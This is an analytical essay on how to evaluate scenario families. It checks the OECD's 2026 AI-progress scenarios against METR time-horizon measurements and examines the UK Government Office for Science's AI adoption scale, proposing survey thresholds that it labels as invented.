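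Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), reported in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery whose future was very uncertain, and the strategy had to meet several objectives at once. They all used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options, but it presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

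Both groups explored the options in similar ways, so scenarios didn't help people discover strategies that the other group had missed. But people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often in their final decisions. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the attention these people paid to the worst futures.

Whether such a choice is an improvement depends on how likely the worst futures are. Suppose a generous fishing quota earns £100 million if the stock stays healthy and £10 million if it declines, while a cautious quota earns £70 million or £50 million respectively. The cautious quota is more robust, but it earns more on average only if the chance of a decline is above 43 per cent. Someone who can't afford to earn only £10 million may prefer it even if a decline is much less likely. The experiment shows that scenarios make people more cautious, but it doesn't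 show whether people were too reckless without them.

It also shows how much the worst scenario in a family matters. If even that scenario stops short of a complete collapse of the stock, people who study it may still feel better prepared than people who saw a forecast and knew it could be wrong.

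## A worked evaluation of AI scenario families

In February 2026, the OECD published four scenarios for AI progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026): Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Each includes a rule for how fast AI systems' time horizons grow. METR has since measured newer systems, so an evaluator can already compare the family with an outcome. All four paths were too low, but some of the gap comes from a change in METR's test and some may be measurement error.

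### The four rules

When Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios, using information up to October 2025, time horizons in software engineering had been doubling about every seven months. The scenarios differ in whether and how this doubling time changes. The last column gives the OECD's own figures for a 50 per cent success rate.

| Scenario | Rule | First intervals, in months | Time horizon in mid-2030 |
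|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 7 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 7, 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The interval stays the same | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios. They say the evidence is too weak to discount any of them, which is the non-exclusion reading. The experts they consulted all thought a wide range of performance levels plausible, but mostly expected levels that fit Progress Slows or Progress Continues. A reader who gives each scenario a probability of a quarter therefore probably gives the other two more weight than these experts would.

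### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new systems, describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time for the task.
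4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it passes 80.

The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50 per cent and 26 minutes at 80 per cent. These two figures imply a β of 0.58, so each doubling of the task's length cut the odds of success by about 44 per cent. Because both horizons come from the same curve, they are not independent tests of a scenario family.

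A system with a horizon of about two hours may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the AI system usually takes much less time.

### The paths in May 2026

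The starting value for rebuilding the OECD's paths is GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon, which the paper gives as 217 minutes in its text and 137 in its table. METR's figure was 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so 217 looks like a misreading. The OECD's projections seem to use the right figure, since eight doublings of 137 minutes come to 24 days, as in Progress Continues, while eight doublings of 217 minutes would come to 39 days.

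METR then changed its test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published five days before the OECD's paper, introduced a suite of 228 tasks in place of the earlier 170. It contains 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, compared with 14 before. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the system was the same. Later measurements use the new suite, so a fair comparison has to start from 214. (By coincidence, the mistaken 217 leads to almost the same paths.)

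In May 2026, nine months after GPT-5, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Under Progress Continues, nine months is 9/7, or 1.29, doublings, which raises 26 minutes to 63. Under Progress Accelerates, the first doubling takes seven months and the second takes 6.3, so the remaining two months cover 2/6.3 of the second doubling. That makes 1.32 doublings in total, which raises 26 minutes to 65.

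| | 80% success, from 26 minutes | 50% success, from 137 minutes | 50% success, from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 52 minutes | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Progress Slows | 61 minutes | 5.3 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Progress Continues | 63 minutes | 5.6 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 65 minutes | 5.7 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 186 minutes | No result on the old suite | At least 16 hours |

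The OECD's rules do not determine whether the first interval has already changed. If it has, the family spans 52 to 72 minutes at 80 per cent success and 7.1 to 9.9 hours at 50 per cent on the new suite.

METR's results are above the range either way. Its 50 per cent figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80 per cent figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Government Office for Science cites an earlier METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, which is also above the OECD's paths, as they would have been between 5.6 and 7.1 hours on the new suite at that time.

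### How much of the gap is measurement

The change of suite explains part of the gap at 80 per cent success. If GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon rose by the same 55 per cent as its 50 per cent horizon, it would be 40 minutes on the new tasks. The family's range for May 2026 would then be 80 to 112 minutes. An outcome of 186 minutes would still be 1.7 times the top of that range, compared with 2.6 times before the adjustment.

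Measurement error could explain the rest. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon has a 95 per cent interval from 117 to 480 minutes, and the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is wider. The horizon grew by 2.2 doublings between the two systems, compared with 1.5 on the family's fastest path. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal on a scale of doublings, the error in the measured growth has a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. The excess over the fastest path is then less than one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because the two systems attempted many of the same tasks, so some of the errors will cancel.

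METR knows least about the tasks that matter most for the newest systems. It measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A result from late 2025 shows how unstable such a comparison can be. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier system from Anthropic, had an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. The OECD's paths had by then reached roughly 33 to 37 minutes, so the system was below all of them. But its 50 per cent horizon was 289 minutes, far above the paths' 170 to 195. Its curve was flatter than GPT-5's, so it did better on long tasks without doing much better on short ones. An evaluator who used only the 80 per cent horizon and stopped in December would have concluded that progress was slower than in all four scenarios,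 but five months later the same measure supported the opposite conclusion.

The statistician William Fithian gives a reason to distrust the 80 per cent starting value in particular. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. A small improvement in a system, or a small error in measuring it, can therefore move its horizon across most of the range. GPT-5's 26-minute horizon lies near the top of the range. According to a comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread about METR's results, the 95 per cent interval for that figure runs from 8 to 65 minutes.

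Fithian's finding also affects the OECD's rules, which treat every doubling as an equal step. Raising the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more improvement than raising it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. If AI systems had kept improving at the same underlying rate, growth in horizons should have slowed after GPT-5 passed the range where horizons are easier to lengthen. That makes the rise to 186 minutes harder to dismiss.

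### A growth rate that was already too slow

The trend over many systems is better evidence than any pair of them. These are METR's doubling times, with 95 per cent intervals where it gives them:

| Period | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of seven months is about 213 days. That fits the whole period since 2019, but it is outside the intervals for the period since 2023 on both suites. The OECD used the longer period for all four scenarios. Even in Progress Accelerates, the doubling time drops below 131 days only with the sixth doubling, which begins around the end of 2027. The most extreme scenario in the family would therefore take about two years to reach a pace that METR already considered the average for 2023 to 2025.

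For comparison, suppose a reader in February 2026 had built a simple reference family by starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes and extending METR's three trends on the new suite to May. This family would have given horizons of 9.4, 15.2 and 30.4 hours, a range that spans 1.70 doublings and includes 16 hours. The OECD's range, at its widest, spans 0.49 doublings and misses 16 hours by 0.69 doublings. The OECD's family is better only if one doubling of miss counts for less than about 1.8 doublings of width. Since the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, the miss may have been larger and this threshold lower.

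This comparison is a little unfair to the OECD, because its evidence ended three months before METR published the table. Still, METR's older suite also showed faster growth in recent years, and the OECD could have added a fifth scenario that started from the recent pace with little effort.

### Members that have hardly separated

Progress Accelerates was closest in May 2026, but that is only weak evidence for it over Progress Continues. At 80 per cent success, its path was only 2 minutes above Progress Continues, while the outcome was about two hours above both. Suppose the measured horizon has an error with a standard deviation of three quarters of a doubling, roughly what GPT-5's interval implies. By Bayes' rule, the outcome of 186 minutes then multiplies the odds of Progress Accelerates against Progress Continues by only 1.1. An evaluator who had given the two equal weights would raise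 the probability of Progress Accelerates from 50 to 52 per cent.

The early data therefore mostly test what the members have in common, which is their starting value and their initial growth rate. The members separate later. This table shows the paths at 80 per cent success, starting from 26 minutes:

| | May 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
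| Progress Slows | 61 minutes | 2.4 hours | 4.6 hours | 12 hours |
| Progress Continues | 63 minutes | 3.8 hours | 13 hours | 135 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 65 minutes | 5.2 hours | 35 hours | Over 730 hours |

In May 2026, the highest path was a quarter above the lowest. By June 2030, Progress Continues is more than ten times as high as Progress Slows and about 150 times as high as Progress Stalls. The OECD doesn't extend its paths beyond 730 hours because it considers the measure meaningless for longer tasks. METR's intervals for recent systems range from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, or wider, so an evaluator can hardly tell two scenarios apart until they differ by a factor of two. Progress Continues doesn't reach twice the level of Progress Slows until around December 2027.

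Progress Stalls is an exception. A plateau sets a ceiling for every later date, so one reliable measurement above the ceiling refutes the path. On the new suite the ceiling is 7.1 hours at 50 per cent success, and even the lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is above that. Unless METR badly underestimated GPT-5, Progress Stalls has failed as a path for software tasks. AI progress may still stall, but only at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

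An evaluator can tell the members apart sooner by following computer use than software engineering, although the trend for computer use rests on fewer data. The OECD applied the same four rules to seven kinds of task, each with its own doubling time. For any kind, the horizon under Progress Continues is twice as long as under Progress Slows after about four of the original doubling times. That takes 28 months for software, but only 16 for using a computer to achieve a specific goal, where the horizon had been doubling every 4 months. For autonomous driving, with a doubling time of 20 months, it takes more than six years, so the OECD's own period ends too early to distinguish the two.

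### The OECD's defence

Hobbs and colleagues call their exact projections illustrative. The Progress Accelerates scenario assumes that each doubling is 10 per cent faster, a figure they describe as "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the scenario would come about in 2027 if the figure were 30 per cent. It could come about in 2034 if the figure were 3 per cent, and in 2037 with no acceleration. They also say that the curves were only one of many inputs, and that the literature, the main trends and the interviews mattered more.

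This is a good defence of the written scenarios. In Progress Continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many professional tasks that would take a person about a month, but they still struggle with physical tasks and complicated social situations. A high score on software tasks in 2026 is consistent with that scenario.

The defence is weaker for anyone who used the curves to decide when to act. Suppose a ministry wanted a policy in place before AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person eight hours 80 per cent of the time. The paths that reach this level do so between September 2027 and July 2029. But METR's figure for May 2026 was already at a level that the fastest path doesn't reach until February 2027. The ministry would have good reason to start earlier, even if the OECD never meant its curves as forecasts.

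For mid-2030, the family of scenarios ranges from a plateau at 4 hours to an open-ended "over a month". No task horizon can be too long for this range, and one can be too short only if AI systems get worse or hardly improve. The OECD will therefore deserve no credit if the 2030 outcome falls inside it. The family can be wrong about task length almost only at the intermediate dates, so if the curves don't count, hardly any outcome could contradict it.

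Even sorting the 2030 outcome into one of the four scenarios could be difficult, because the OECD converts minutes into days of 24 hours. The 24 days in Progress Continues are 584 hours of work, which would take someone with a 40-hour week more than three months. In the scenario's text, however, the tasks take "roughly a month", or about 170 hours. An AI system with a 170-hour horizon would fit that text, but on a scale of doublings it would be almost exactly halfway between the 2 days in Progress Slows and the 24 days in Progress Continues.

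### Newer results and messier work

METR extended its test again in the autumn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

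The systems did much worse on the tasks that call for judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator can't compare horizons from this test with the starting value of 214 minutes, because the tasks have changed. METR would have to run GPT-5, or another system from 2025, on the new tasks first.

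The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing OpenAI's data about its own research work. He says the horizon on this work at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR partly agrees. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most real work, and reports that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program checks it.

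So the family was probably too low on well-specified software tasks, but there is no good evidence that it was too low on professional work in general. The OECD's scenarios cover both kinds of work, but its numbers come from benchmarks. If horizons on messier work grow more slowly, Progress Slows could fairly describe what AI does in offices in 2030 even though all four curves are too low for METR's tasks.

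### The British scale for adoption

A fast rise in capability doesn't tell anyone how widely firms use AI, so adoption needs a test of its own. On the Government Office for Science's five-point scale for adoption, Slow Burn scores 1 and Open Frontier about 3. The office describes only the two ends of the scale:

| Score | Use | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals and businesses use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and in certain sectors | Significant constraints |
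| 5 | AI is embedded throughout businesses, the economy and daily life | Significant access and autonomy |

An obvious check on this is the Business Insights and Conditions Survey of the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which firms report whether they use AI. But the result is a percentage of firms, and no percentage corresponds to a score. A result of 18 per cent in 2030, the same as in recent American surveys, would suggest a score of 1 or something below the scale, since even a 1 is supposed to mean widespread use. A result of 60 per cent could mean a 1 if those firms let AI do little without approval, or a 4 if they let it act freely.

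The scale also combines wider use of AI with greater AI autonomy, though the two needn't rise together. Most firms in every sector might use AI but keep it under close control, or a few sectors might hand over whole processes to it while the rest hardly use it. Neither future fits anywhere on the scale from 1 to 5.

The office also does not rate the present. It says adoption has grown a great deal, citing about 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in mid-2024 and 800 million in late 2025. But these are users worldwide, and the scale concerns how much users rely on AI and how much they let it do. Without a score for June 2026, when the office published the scenarios, readers can't tell whether a 2 in 2030 would be a rise.

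### What the survey can still test

The family does include one claim that a survey of firms can refute. The office expects adoption to keep increasing, though at varying speeds, and even the lowest score means widespread use. If the share of firms using AI is lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, the whole family was wrong. This is a weak test, because few people would have expected a fall.

Slow Burn adds a more specific claim, that adoption is concentrated in well-resourced, digital-native firms in finance, technology, professional services and life sciences. A survey that reports results by industry and firm size can show whether this is true. But concentration alone doesn't identify Slow Burn, because the office expects uneven adoption in all its scenarios. The evaluator would need to know how uneven adoption has to be, and the scenario gives no threshold.

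A survey that asks only whether firms use AI can't measure other parts of the scale, such as how often they use it, how many of their tasks involve it, or whether it may send a payment or change a record without someone's approval. That last part, autonomy, is half of the scale, so a score based on the survey would leave out half of what the office meant.

More precise wording would have solved most of this. The office could have published a table like the one below, with thresholds for the last survey of 2030. The numbers are invented.

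| Score | Firms using AI at least weekly | The same share in the industry that uses it least | Firms that let AI complete some transactions without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 40% | Under 15% | Under 5% |
| 2 | 40 to 54% | 15 to 29% | 5 to 14% |
| 3 | 55 to 69% | 30 to 44% | 15 to 24% |
| 4 | 70 to 84% | 45 to 59% | 25 to 39% |
| 5 | 85% or more | 60% or more | 40% or more |

Suppose the survey then found 62, 20 and 8 per cent. Adoption would score 3 on the first measure and 2 on the other two. Together, the three results would indicate broad but shallow use, somewhere between Open Frontier and Slow Burn. An evaluator who used only the first measure would conclude that adoption had matched Open Frontier.

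The office would also have had to ask the statisticians to add two questions in 2026, because the answers for earlier years couldn't be collected in 2030. It would have needed a rule for changes in wording too. If the statisticians reword a question, they can put both versions to the same firms once and publish both results, so that evaluators can separate a real rise in adoption from an effect of the wording. METR did something similar when it ran GPT-5 on both of its suites. Without that comparison, an evaluator would have mistaken the 55 per cent difference between the two results for AI progress.
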